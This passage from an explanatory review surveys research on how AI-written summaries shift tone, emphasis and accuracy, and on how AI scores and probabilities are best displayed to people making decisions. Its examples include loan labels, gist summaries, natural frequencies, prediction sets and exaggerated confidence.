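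One reviewer objected that summarising always involves choosing what to emphasise, and that without human summaries for comparison nobody can tell whether these rates are high. Alessa and colleagues answered that they had picked texts where editorial judgement shouldn't apply, because a summary of a product review should keep the buyer's opinion and every part of an interview is equally valid. The editor overseeing the peer review accepted this for product reviews but not for interviews, since there would be no point in summarising a text whose parts all mattered equally. This seems right, because an interviewer often begins by introducing the topic, and a good summary will resemble that introduction.

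A fairer test of position keeps the texts the same and changes only their order. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that when a model summarized several news articles, those it received first influenced the summary more. The measured size of such effects also depends on how researchers match a summary to its source. Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, in *Not Lost After All*, point out that many earlier studies counted shared strings of words, which fails when a summary is worded very differently from its source. They compared pairs of sentences by meaning instead, and question how strong position bias is.

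### Attempts to reduce these changes

In their preprint, Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways to improve the output, 15 of them for summaries. Some only change the instructions, for example by telling the model to stay neutral and cover every part of the text. Others split the source into parts, reorder it, or adjust the probabilities the model uses to pick each word. The table gives results for one model, Llama-3-8B, on Amazon reviews. Coverage is the average similarity between the summary and the three parts of the source.

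| Method | Coverage | Primacy score | Framing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarise each third separately, at equal length | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjust randomness while writing | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Instruct the model to be neutral and complete | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

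Summarising by thirds brought summaries closer to every part of the source, although it doubled the primacy score. Similarity rose from 0.855 to 0.925 for the beginning, from 0.837 to 0.904 for the middle and by about as much for the end. The average gap between beginning and middle grew only slightly, from 0.018 to 0.021, but this pushed many more summaries over the 0.05 threshold. A developer who looked only at the primacy score would reject the method despite the gains in similarity.

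Alessa and colleagues ran the 15 methods on three models and two sets of texts, and the primacy score fell in only one of the 90 combinations. It rose even when they shuffled the sentences at random, which removes any advantage of coming first in the original. Something the treated runs share, perhaps longer summaries, may explain part of the rise. If so, the methods are easier to compare with one another than with the untreated model, and by that comparison shuffling and summarising by thirds do relatively well.

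The methods for preserving tone worked on some models and not on others. Instructing the model to be neutral cut framing changes in reviews from 34.5 to 25.5 percent for Phi-3-mini, the worst of the three models, but raised them from 14.9 to 24.0 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. Making negative words less likely gave Llama-3-8B its best result on reviews, an improvement of nine reviews in a thousand, but raised framing changes on interviews from 21.9 to 24.9 percent. This method can also only make summaries less negative, so using it on a patient record full of bad news would make the patient sound healthier than he is. A hospital that wants to use one of these methods would have to test it on its own model and documents.

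The other three methods concern fact-checking, in which the models had to say whether a news event had happened, without an article to consult. Alessa and colleagues report that models hallucinated on 60.33 percent of questions about events after their training, but this is not an error rate for summaries. One method asked the models to label each answer "high confidence" or "low confidence", which helped two of the three models. The third, Llama-3-8B, labeled at least 98 percent of its answers high confidence, although it correctly judged both the true and the false version of a recent story only 19 percent of the time. Displaying that model's confidence labels would give users unfounded reassurance.

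### Conclusions broader than the research

Summaries of research can mislead by dropping the limits of a finding. If a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 40 adults under 60, a summary might state that the drug reduces pain. A doctor who read only the summary would think that the trial applied to a 71-year-old patient.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries made broader claims than the originals, for example by generalising beyond the people studied, putting past-tense results in the present tense, or turning findings into recommendations. Most of the models broadened the claims, even when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct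 comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

The human comparison answers reviewers' objection to Alessa and colleagues, because it shows that people keep more of the limits when they summarise research. The wording test is strict, though. Scientists often write "the drug reduces pain" in their own conclusions, and an expert reader may mentally add "in this trial", but a patient or a busy doctor from another field is less likely to do so. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in this study too, but the newest ones tested date from early 2025, so the rates don't apply to the models of late 2026.

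### Omissions and additions in patient records

The measures in the studies so far penalise a summary for departing from its source, but doctors who read summaries can also judge whether they include the right things. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, asked seven doctors working in English general practice to write 70 simulated patient records, each with a list of conditions and medicines and notes from ten consultations. For each record, GPT-4 and a doctor who hadn't written it got the same instruction to write a paragraph of about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. Three other doctors then rated both summaries with the full record available, without being told who had written which.

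The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. The AI summaries were better at including important information, but they contained much more unnecessary material. Raters agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 91.9 percent of cases for the doctors and 40.5 percent for GPT-4. In the emergency department example, this suggests that an AI summary is more likely to mention the old blood clot but may surround it with less important facts. Which fault matters more depends on the reader's time. A doctor can quickly skip an irrelevant line in a 100-word paragraph, but she has to open the record to find a missing fact.

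The AI summaries were about as accurate as the doctors', with raters finding 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors'. They called only one error a hallucination. GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a diabetes medicine because the patient's blood sugar control was getting worse. In the record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't yet been done. Like the invented fever in the radiography summary, the error is plausible and hard to spot, and a reader might conclude that the diabetes was out of control.

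The AI summaries were also more consistent. The three raters' scores for the same summary differed by an average of 1.38 points for GPT-4 and 2.04 for the doctors. The AI summary scored higher in 25 of the 70 cases. More raters were willing to accept the AI summaries for clinical use without edits, even though the AI summaries scored lower overall. The doctors spent a median of just over seven minutes reading a record before they started writing, while GPT-4 produced its summary in 16 seconds. A general practitioner in Britain has ten minutes for a standard appointment, so the realistic alternative to an AI summary is often a quick look at the latest notes.

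Several features of the study limit what hospitals can conclude from it. The raters correctly guessed the author nearly 90 percent of the time, so any liking or dislike of AI could have affected their scores. All seven doctors were also co-authors of the paper. A record of ten consultations is very short compared with the emergency charts that Patterson and colleagues counted. Omissions are likely to be more common in summaries of long records, and raters are likely to miss more of them, because they have to find a fact in the source before they can notice that the summary left it out. GPT-4 wrote its summaries between November 2023 and January 2024, so a current model might well do better.

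### Why studies of AI news disagree

Two large studies of AI and news had very different results. One is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrongly attributed in 31 percent, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems.

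In July 2026, Xia, Batorski and colleagues reported in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* that the summary features in three web browsers performed much better than expected. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets. A language model split each summary into sentences and compared each sentence with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The other 14.7 percent contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Microsoft Edge did best, with 88.3 percent of sentences supported, followed by Perplexity Comet with 83.4 percent and Google Chrome with 76.6 percent.

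Much of the disagreement comes from whether a study scores single sentences or whole answers. Xia and colleagues also checked 90 summaries by hand, and these averaged just under ten sentences each. If 2.5 percent of sentences contradict the article, there is about one contradiction for every four summaries, so at most about a quarter of summaries contain one. This is close to the broadcasters' finding of major accuracy problems in 20 percent of answers, although the two studies define an error differently. If unsupported sentences of both kinds were spread at random, more than 80 percent of summaries would contain at least one. They probably cluster in the worse summaries, which would lower that figure. Even so, summaries could be 82.8 percent accurate when scored by sentence while most of them contain an unsupported sentence.

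The tasks also differed. A browser summarises the article on the screen, while an assistant that answers a question about the news has to find suitable articles, decide which to trust and credit them correctly. The most common problems in the broadcasters' study were with sources. Browsers largely avoid these problems because the source is the page the user opened. Xia and colleagues draw the same distinction between their study and earlier audits of chatbots. A hospital tool that summarises one discharge letter is closer to the browser, and one that answers questions by searching a patient's whole record is closer to the assistant.

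The age of the products and the choice of judge may also explain some of the difference. The broadcasters collected the assistants' answers in May and June 2025, when the products ran on older models. No study has put the same questions to old and new products under the same rules, so it is unknown how much of the difference is real improvement. Journalists may be stricter judges than a language model, since they know the background to a story and notice misleading emphasis. Xia and colleagues validated their automatic scoring against human judgements, and found in a manual check that faults seldom came from wholly invented content. More often, the summary rephrased something imprecisely or added background information. Accurate background still counts as unverifiable, so 82.8 percent may understate the share of sentences that are true.

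The two kinds of study differ more in how they judge changes in tone than in what changes they find. Xia and colleagues found that 34.8 percent of negative articles received a more neutral summary and that 56.1 percent of angry articles lost some or all of their anger. They count this as an improvement, whereas Alessa and colleagues count any move from negative to neutral as a fault. A calmer summary may well serve a reader who wants the facts of a partisan article, but it may serve her badly if the anger is part of the news, as in a report on how residents reacted to a hospital closure. Summaries can also add emotion. Among articles that expressed no fear, 11.7 percent received summaries that did.

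The browsers also neutralised some kinds of articles more often than others. They produced a more neutral summary for 41.2 percent of articles favourable to the Republican Party but 22.6 percent of articles hostile to it. Edge reduced the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that the first difference may arise because articles express praise and criticism in different ways. Whatever the cause, the effect on readers would be the same, and accuracy scores would not reflect it because each sentence in a summary could be true.

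### Errors in the source and effects on readers

A comparison with the source assumes that the source is right. If the record of the man in the emergency department wrongly listed him as still taking his blood thinner, a summary that repeated the error would pass every check described so far. In February 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a test in which researchers planted false medical claims in realistic texts. Language models often accepted the claims, and did so more readily in hospital discharge notes than in social media posts. A model that always repeated its source's claims would score well on faithfulness but badly on this test. The safest behaviour for a decision aid is probably to report what is in the record and flag any conflict, such as one between a medicines list that includes the blood thinner and a letter that stops it. A sentence-by-sentence score might mark such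 a warning as unverifiable, because no passage in the record contains it.

These studies also can't show how much a given change matters. When a peer reviewer asked Alessa and colleagues whether a framing-change rate of 10 percent would be acceptable, they agreed that nobody yet knows what the threshold is. They added an experiment in which people were more likely to choose a product after reading an AI summary with an altered tone than after reading the original review, so some of these changes do affect decisions. Others surely don't, while a single omission that barely affects any of these scores could change what a doctor decides.

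## Experiments on how scores and probabilities are shown

The effect of presentation is easier to test with a number than with a summary. A researcher can show people the same score as a percentage, a label or a count, and compare how often they decide correctly. Only the display changes, so any difference in their decisions is due to it.

### Loan scores as percentages and as labels

In October and early November 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their coarsening method on 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. The participants reviewed real applications to the lender Home Credit, which had recorded whether each applicant repaid on time. Each application showed the size of the loan and its repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in the job, and three credit scores. Participants estimated the chance of repayment, then approved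 or refused the loan. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, so a wrong approval cost them as much as a wrong refusal.

After ten practice cases, every participant worked through five blocks of ten applications in random order. One block had no AI. Another showed the AI's estimated chance of repayment as a percentage. The other three showed only whether the estimate was above or below a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70 percent.

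| What participants saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's estimate as a percentage | 69.8% |
| Label: above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Label: above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Label: above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Participants did 4 points better with the label that had a 50 percent cutoff than with the percentage, and 6 points better than with no AI. They also decided about 7 percent faster with that label than with the percentage, saving roughly three seconds per application. They did no better with the other two labels than with no AI, so a label helped only when its cutoff was in the right place, which in theory is close to 50 percent for these payoffs. Showing the percentage gave no clear improvement over showing the application alone.

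Dreyfuss and Hoong registered the two main comparisons in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a chance result from among many. But the sample was small. The AEA RCT Registry (2024), where economists record their trials, lists a planned sample of 300 people. With the margin of error, the 4-point advantage could be anywhere from about 1 point to 7, and it shrinks to 2.9 points after an adjustment for differences between the applications in each block.

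Most of the improvement came from specialists approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused. The specialists gave their own reading of an application too much weight, like Ines, the lender in the earlier example who double-counts her own impression, and the label made borderline cases look stronger. With the label at 50 percent, specialists typically followed the AI when their own estimate was between about 40 and 90 percent.

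Not everyone wanted the display that worked best on average. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered participants a choice at the end, 69 chose the percentage, 45 chose a label and 35 preferred no AI. Many would have set the cutoff above 50 percent. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest this is because lenders learn to look for clearly good applicants. Another possible explanation is that a default costs their employers more than a lost customer does, which would make a higher cutoff sensible in their normal work.

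The label also helped some people more than others. With the 50 percent label, men's accuracy rose by 9.5 points compared with no AI and women's by only 2.6, although the two groups did about equally well unaided. Specialists with less experience gained more than their senior colleagues. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore built a statistical model of each person's decisions and used it to predict how that person would do with each label on 1,000 new applications. Based on these predictions, 55 percent of the specialists would keep the 50 percent cutoff, 30 percent would move to 70 and 15 percent to 30. The model predicted that these personal thresholds would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points.

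That figure is a prediction. Each specialist had made only ten decisions with each display, so some of the apparent best matches are probably due to chance. Hoong and Dreyfuss registered a follow-up (*Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, 2025) with 200 to 300 loan staff, half of whom would receive personal thresholds. The registry entry lists no results.

### Outside knowledge and different stakes

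The main limit of the loan experiment is that the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. Someone who approved every applicant the AI scored above 50 percent would have been right 82 percent of the time, eight points more than participants managed with the best display. The label closed about a third of the gap between accuracy with the percentage display and that 82 percent, and a bank free to let the software decide would have closed all of it.

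The result might be different for a lender who has interviewed the applicant and learned something that isn't in the file. To combine the interview with the AI's estimate, she needs to know whether the estimate is 51 or 95 percent. If it is 51, a bad interview should probably change her mind. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running experiments in which people have this kind of private information.

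Agarwal and colleagues tested a coarser display on people who had knowledge of their own. In their fact-checking experiment, 2,000 people each judged 40 statements from Wikipedia. They could search the web, but the AI (GPT-4o) couldn't. Participants were right 68.9 percent of the time without the AI's estimate, 72.3 percent with it, and 72.5 percent when the display had only three levels. The difference between the last two figures is well within the range of chance, and participants spent about as long on each statement with either display.

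Coarsening did no measurable harm here, but it didn't improve accuracy or speed. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they tested different displays. Agarwal and colleagues' three levels were still probabilities. Participants saw 24, 57 or 81 percent, which was the average for the group of statements. No participant saw a two-way label, so we still don't know whether one would help or harm people who have useful knowledge of their own.

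Like the loan specialists, the fact-checkers trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's figure about the right weight but gave their own evidence too much. If so, a display that only tries to make the AI look more trustworthy addresses the wrong problem.

The loan result also applies to only one decision threshold. Participants lost the same amount from either kind of error, so they did best by approving even applicants whose chance of repayment was just above 50 percent. Karl, the lender in the earlier example who needs a 75 percent chance, would lose money on those applicants. The 50 percent label did well because it led to more of these approvals, which would be a reason for Karl to avoid it. Personal thresholds wouldn't solve this, because the model also set them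 to maximise accuracy. The percentage did worse on Dreyfuss and Hoong's test, but it was the only AI display in the experiment that Karl could have used for his own stakes.

### Gist and verbatim displays

"Above 50%" is simpler than a percentage, but the user still has to work out what it means for the decision. Fuzzy-trace theory suggests that a display should help with this step. According to the theory, people store information in several forms at once, including the exact number or wording (the verbatim form) and its bottom-line meaning (the gist). People tend to decide using the simplest gist that distinguishes their options, and experts rely on gist more than novices do.

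*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) tested the idea with Information Tracer, a tool that reports how a web link has spread on social media. It might report that 52.37 percent of the posts sharing an article come from the most active 10 percent of accounts. Most people don't know whether that is a lot. The gist is that the share is suspiciously high, because ordinary articles spread more evenly, and that a few busy accounts may be pushing this one.

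In one experiment, 205 participants recruited online in 2021 rated how likely it was that links belonged to coordinated misinformation campaigns. All of them received a description of how the tool calculates its figures. Participants who also received the gist of the figures were better at identifying links that might be part of a campaign than those who had only the exact figures. People with stronger mathematical skills found the output easier to understand, but the gist helped regardless of mathematical skill.

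Gleaves and Broniatowski describe the two groups as having the same information, which is true only in a narrow sense because "suspiciously high" includes a comparison with normal articles that "52.37 percent" doesn't. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from the extra knowledge rather than from the format. The result is still useful to a designer, since users rarely know what is normal for a figure they have never seen, but whoever writes the gist has to get the comparison right.

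The writer also has to choose a threshold. Gleaves and Broniatowski discuss credibility ratings for news sites, where a site that sometimes distorts the truth may score above 50 out of 100. Readers may take this to mean "mostly credible", whereas the gist "possibly not credible" would make them more cautious. Both phrases fit the rating, and which is better depends on how much harm comes from believing a false story compared with ignoring a true one. A gist that suits one purpose can therefore mislead readers who have another.

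Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, built a language-model assistant called SERA and tested it in two experiments with 54 participants each. Participants chose between two options, uncovering facts about them one at a time until they decided they had seen enough. With SERA, they could type notes as they went and ask for a summary. The gist version summarised the most important points in the notes, while the verbatim version kept the detailed comparisons. A third condition had no assistant.

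Participants made more accurate choices with SERA and were more confident in them, particularly when the value of each new fact was hard to predict. Gist summaries helped people combine their findings more efficiently, while verbatim summaries led them to explore more. People also seemed less inclined to search for too long with gist summaries, but Quan and Chin report this only as a descriptive pattern, and the samples were too small to settle it.

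After each summary, SERA also asked users what their priorities were or what they still needed to know. This prompt, or the act of taking notes, could explain part of SERA's advantage over no assistant. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the gist and verbatim versions, because both included these steps. Since SERA worked only from the user's own notes, the experiments also provide little evidence about the risk of omissions when software summarises a record that the user hasn't read.

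### Natural frequencies

Many aids raise an alarm instead of showing a probability, and the user has to work out how seriously to take it. Suppose 1 percent of the people an aid screens are ill. The aid flags 90 percent of those who are ill and 9 percent of those who are healthy. Many people would conclude that someone it flags is very likely to be ill. The correct calculation is

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

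Natural frequencies express the same facts by counting people in a single group. For example, of 1,000 people, 10 are ill. The aid flags 9 of them, along with about 89 of the 990 healthy people, so roughly 9 of the 98 people it flags are ill, or about one in eleven. The counts make it easier to see that false alarms outnumber correct flags, even though the aid flags only a small share of healthy people, because there are so many more healthy people than ill ones. The reader also has less arithmetic to do, since the counts already include how common the illness is.

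Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students Bayesian reasoning problems. The students reasoned correctly in 16 percent of cases with percentages and 46 percent with natural frequencies. Doctors improved by a similar amount in a later study by the same researchers. The gains are often smaller in other studies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the results of many such experiments in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* and found that the share of correct answers rose from about 4 percent to 24 percent, a large improvement that still leaves about three quarters of people with the wrong answer. When a display can state the result, such as "about 9 in 98", it should do so instead of leaving the user to work it out.

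The counts in a natural frequency have to come from one group. "90 of every 100 ill people and 9 of every 100 healthy people" uses two groups and leaves out how many people are ill, so the reader has to do the same calculation as with percentages.

Natural frequencies help people calculate a probability, but an aid that reports a calibrated 9 percent chance of illness has already done the calculation, so "9 in 100" only rewords the result. Rewording may still help. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested ways of showing an AI's uncertainty in a skin cancer screening task. Calibrating the AI's confidence wasn't enough by itself. When the confidence was also presented as a frequency, participants adjusted their reliance to it better and were less inclined to stick with their first opinion. This supports using frequencies to express an AI's confidence, but the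 study didn't test the full calculation that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage studied.

Counts of this kind hold for one population and one alarm setting. In a specialist clinic where 100 in 1,000 patients are ill, the same aid would flag 90 of the ill patients and 81 healthy ones, so more than half of its alarms would be right. A more sensitive setting would also change the counts. A hospital that copies "9 in 98" from the manufacturer's leaflet could therefore mislead its doctors, even if the figure was correct where the manufacturer measured it.

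### Showing several possible diagnoses

*Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of showing an AI's output. The 302 participants, from 41 countries, looked at images of skin lesions and chose among seven diagnoses. One display gave the AI's probability for each diagnosis. Another gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant, and a third showed similar images with known diagnoses.

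Showing participants the seven probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 percent, while the other two AI displays did not improve it. A single malignancy score merges diagnoses that the participants had to tell apart, so it couldn't help much with this task. It might work better for a doctor who only has to decide whether to remove the lesion. The finding fits the theory of coarsening, in which merging cases does harm when they call for different answers.

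The least experienced participants gained the most from good AI support, but faulty AI output misled participants at every level of experience, including experts. The study's image classifier is now old, so its accuracy figures don't describe current products. More recent experiments have focused on how many possible answers to show, which the study didn't resolve.

A prediction set is a list of answers that the software rates as plausible, and a longer list indicates more uncertainty. The usual way to build the list is conformal prediction. The developer takes past cases whose correct diagnosis is known and records the probability that the model gave to that diagnosis in each case. The developer then finds the value that 90 percent of these probabilities exceed, say 0.12. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability above 0.12. If it gives melanoma 0.50, a harmless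 mole 0.35 and everything else less than 0.12, the doctor sees "melanoma or mole". As long as new patients resemble the past ones, about 90 percent of lists will contain the correct diagnosis.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with these variable-length lists of possible answers than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often, so the varying length seems to be useful. Whether the lists help more than simpler displays depends on the task. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared them with displays of the AI's top answer or top few answers. The lists did no better on easy images, and sometimes did worse, but they were more helpful on images unlike those the model was trained on, especially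 when the lists were short.

People can also do worse by departing from the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports a study of 2,751 participants in which those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could choose any answer. A hospital would find this rule hard to accept, because a doctor who correctly suspected a diagnosis missing from the list couldn't enter it.

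A prediction set can mislead in ways that its 90 percent guarantee doesn't prevent. A plain list makes melanoma at 0.50 and a mole at 0.35 look equally likely. A list with only one item looks certain, even though some of these lists will be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so the lists could contain the right answer for 95 percent of people with common conditions and 50 percent of people with a rare one, and still reach 90 percent overall if the rare condition affects about one patient in nine. A high chance of including the right answer also doesn't settle what to do. If a doctor would remove any lesion with a 5 percent chance of being melanoma, a list that only includes diagnoses at 0.12 or above leaves out melanoma for some patients she should treat.

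### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

If people give an AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion, a designer could compensate by making the estimate look stronger than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks. Participants identified the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, and a person's income bracket from census data. They marked their first answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was really an average of earlier participants' answers, which was right about 80 percent of the time and roughly calibrated.

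Participants changed their answers in only about half of cases. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would move their mark and how far. They then used it to find the exaggeration that should make final answers most accurate. If A is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the answer that the AI prefers, the display shows

confidence shown = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed confidence is the AI's real confidence. A larger α makes the displayed confidence rise faster, and β sets its minimum, but neither changes which answer the AI prefers. In an invented example, α = 1 and β = 1 would turn a real confidence of 60 percent into 80 percent, and 70 percent into 86 percent.

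In tests on four tasks with hundreds of people, participants who saw advice with exaggerated confidence gave more accurate final answers, and were more confident in them, than those who saw the original advice. The extra confidence is a doubtful benefit because a false number helped produce it. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. They present it as evidence that designers should consider how people respond to advice.

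Exaggerating a score and coarsening it can correct the same bias, but only exaggeration involves showing a false figure. When the real figure is 60 percent, "above 50%" is true and "80%" is false. Exaggeration also works only as long as users believe the false figure, because anyone who knows the formula can turn 80 percent back into 60. Users who know that a label means "above 50%" still can't recover the score, and the loan specialists did better even though they knew where the cutoff was. Agarwal and colleagues similarly warn that the benefit of exaggerated estimates may wear off as people learn that the estimates aren't calibrated. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants had little chance to learn this, because they received no feedback on individual answers.

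In another experiment, overstating the AI's confidence made its advice less helpful from the start. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, also asked people to identify cities from photographs. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for all 126 participants, but its displayed confidence averaged 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group. Advice with calibrated confidence raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 points over their first answers, compared with 7.2 points for overconfident advice and 6.5 for underconfident advice. People followed wrong advice more often when the AI was overconfident, and only 26 percent of that group noticed the overconfidence.

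The two studies probably disagree because exaggeration helps only when it matches how people use the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted the exaggeration to recorded behaviour, and the advice was more accurate than the participants, who were right 64 to 73 percent of the time on their own. Li and colleagues simply raised the average by ten points. A designer who guesses how much to exaggerate could easily do more harm than good. Designers would also have to estimate the amount again whenever the users or the model changed.

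In a second experiment with another 126 participants, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback on its answers during training. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. They relied less on its bad advice, but they also trusted its answers less in general and rejected more of its good advice, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Fixing a badly calibrated number is better than adding a warning to it.

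Exaggeration also suits only one decision threshold, 50 percent. It keeps every estimate on the same side of 50 percent, so it does no direct harm to someone who only wants to pick the more likely answer. Karl, however, approves loans only above 75 percent. If the display showed an applicant's 70 percent as 86 percent, he would approve the loan and lose 0.2 on average. The label "above 50%" wouldn't tell him whether the applicant had passed 75 percent either, but it wouldn't mislead him into thinking so.

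## Experiments on AI summaries and readers' judgement

A written summary differs from its source in several ways at once, whereas a percentage and a label made from the same score do not. The summary is shorter, its tone may have changed, and it may contain a mistake. If readers of the summary and readers of the source decide differently, any of these could be the reason. To measure the effect of a mistake, researchers need to compare a false summary with an accurate one of similar length. To measure the effect of shortening, they need to compare an accurate summary with the full text. Most experiments with members of the public have made only one of these comparisons, and some have made neither.

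### Willingness to buy

Alessa and colleagues recruited 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, for items such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for readers of the original reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* In their abstract, Alessa and colleagues describe people as 32 percent more likely to buy after reading a summary, which appears to be the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 60 percent.

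A rise of this size is surprising, because the summaries of reviews more often toned down praise, which should put buyers off. The rise was probably this large because the researchers picked summaries with extreme changes of framing for this experiment, such as the rare ones that turned a negative review positive. If 2.2 percent of summaries (the highest rate of such reversals for any model) raised willingness to buy by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average rise across all reviews would be roughly 0.7 points. The more common loss of praise could easily cancel that out. The experiment therefore gives good reason to worry about the rare summary that reverses a review, but a shop can't use it to predict how summaries will affect its sales.

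Length may have contributed too. Three paragraphs about a battery that kept dying probably deter a shopper more than the accurate phrase "short battery life". A third group that read summaries in the tone of the reviews would have separated the effects of length and tone. The participants also only said what they would buy, and people may read more carefully when spending their own money.

### Opinions on debated issues

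Search engines now often place an AI summary above their results. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. A control group saw no AI summary. Everyone else saw one that emphasised either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page.

Summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable than in the control group, and summaries of harms made them 0.27 standard deviations less favourable (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of the people who read about benefits were more favourable than the average person in the control group, compared with 50 percent if the summary had had no effect. This change is modest, but it came from one short text on a single page.

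Xu and colleagues also report effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported, based on tests that combined the two kinds of summary. When the two kinds are considered separately, only summaries of harms had a clear effect, of 0.21 standard deviations on intentions and 0.23 on policy support. Summaries of benefits had effects of 0.09 and 0.04, small enough to be due to chance. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, though the change was clear only for harms. It made no measurable difference to intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the issue, and both kinds tended to have more effect on people who trusted AI in general.

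A summary that lists only harms can be true and still give readers a one-sided impression. Because the two kinds of summary shifted readers' opinions in opposite directions, the slant must explain most of the effect. Nobody in the experiment read a balanced summary, which might have changed opinions much less.

Other summaries can change opinions without being slanted. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated social media discussions with two kinds of AI summary. One described the discussion in words, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. According to *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which describes the study's results, the summaries made polarised discussions look balanced, and the percentages led readers to conform more to the majority. Accurate percentages can still influence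 people. Whether they mislead depends on the topic, since the number of commenters who like a restaurant is some evidence about the food, while the number who believe a rumour may be no evidence that it is true.

### Reading the summary before or after the source

People often see a summary and its source together. Amazon, for example, shows an AI summary of customer reviews alongside the reviews. Wang and colleagues tested how the order in which people read the two affects their judgement. They asked 278 Americans to judge four products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags) as if buying them for a friend. Participants first saw the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and half read the reviews first. After each step, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

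Each product had a positive and a negative summary. Wang and colleagues used Amazon's real summary as one version and reversed its judgements by hand to make the other, for example by changing a camera's autofocus from "fast" to "slow". The reviews were also either all positive or all negative. Participants saw every combination of summary and reviews, including those in which the two contradicted each other.

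Wang and colleagues measured the influence of a summary or a set of reviews by how far it moved the rating in its own direction:

influence = (rating after − rating before) × (+1 if the text is positive, −1 if it is negative)

Suppose someone rates the camera 4 after reading the description, 2 after a negative summary and 4 again after positive reviews. The summary has an influence of (2 − 4) × (−1) = 2, and the reviews have an influence of (4 − 2) × (+1) = 2.

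On average, a summary moved participants' opinions of the product 0.64 points in the summary's direction. The table gives estimates for each case, calculated from Wang and colleagues' statistical model for a participant with an average previous rating.

| Position of the summary | Negative summary | Positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| After the reviews | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

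A negative summary that came first had by far the largest effect. The scale may explain part of the difference between negative and positive summaries. If the seller's description had already given people a good opinion, their ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

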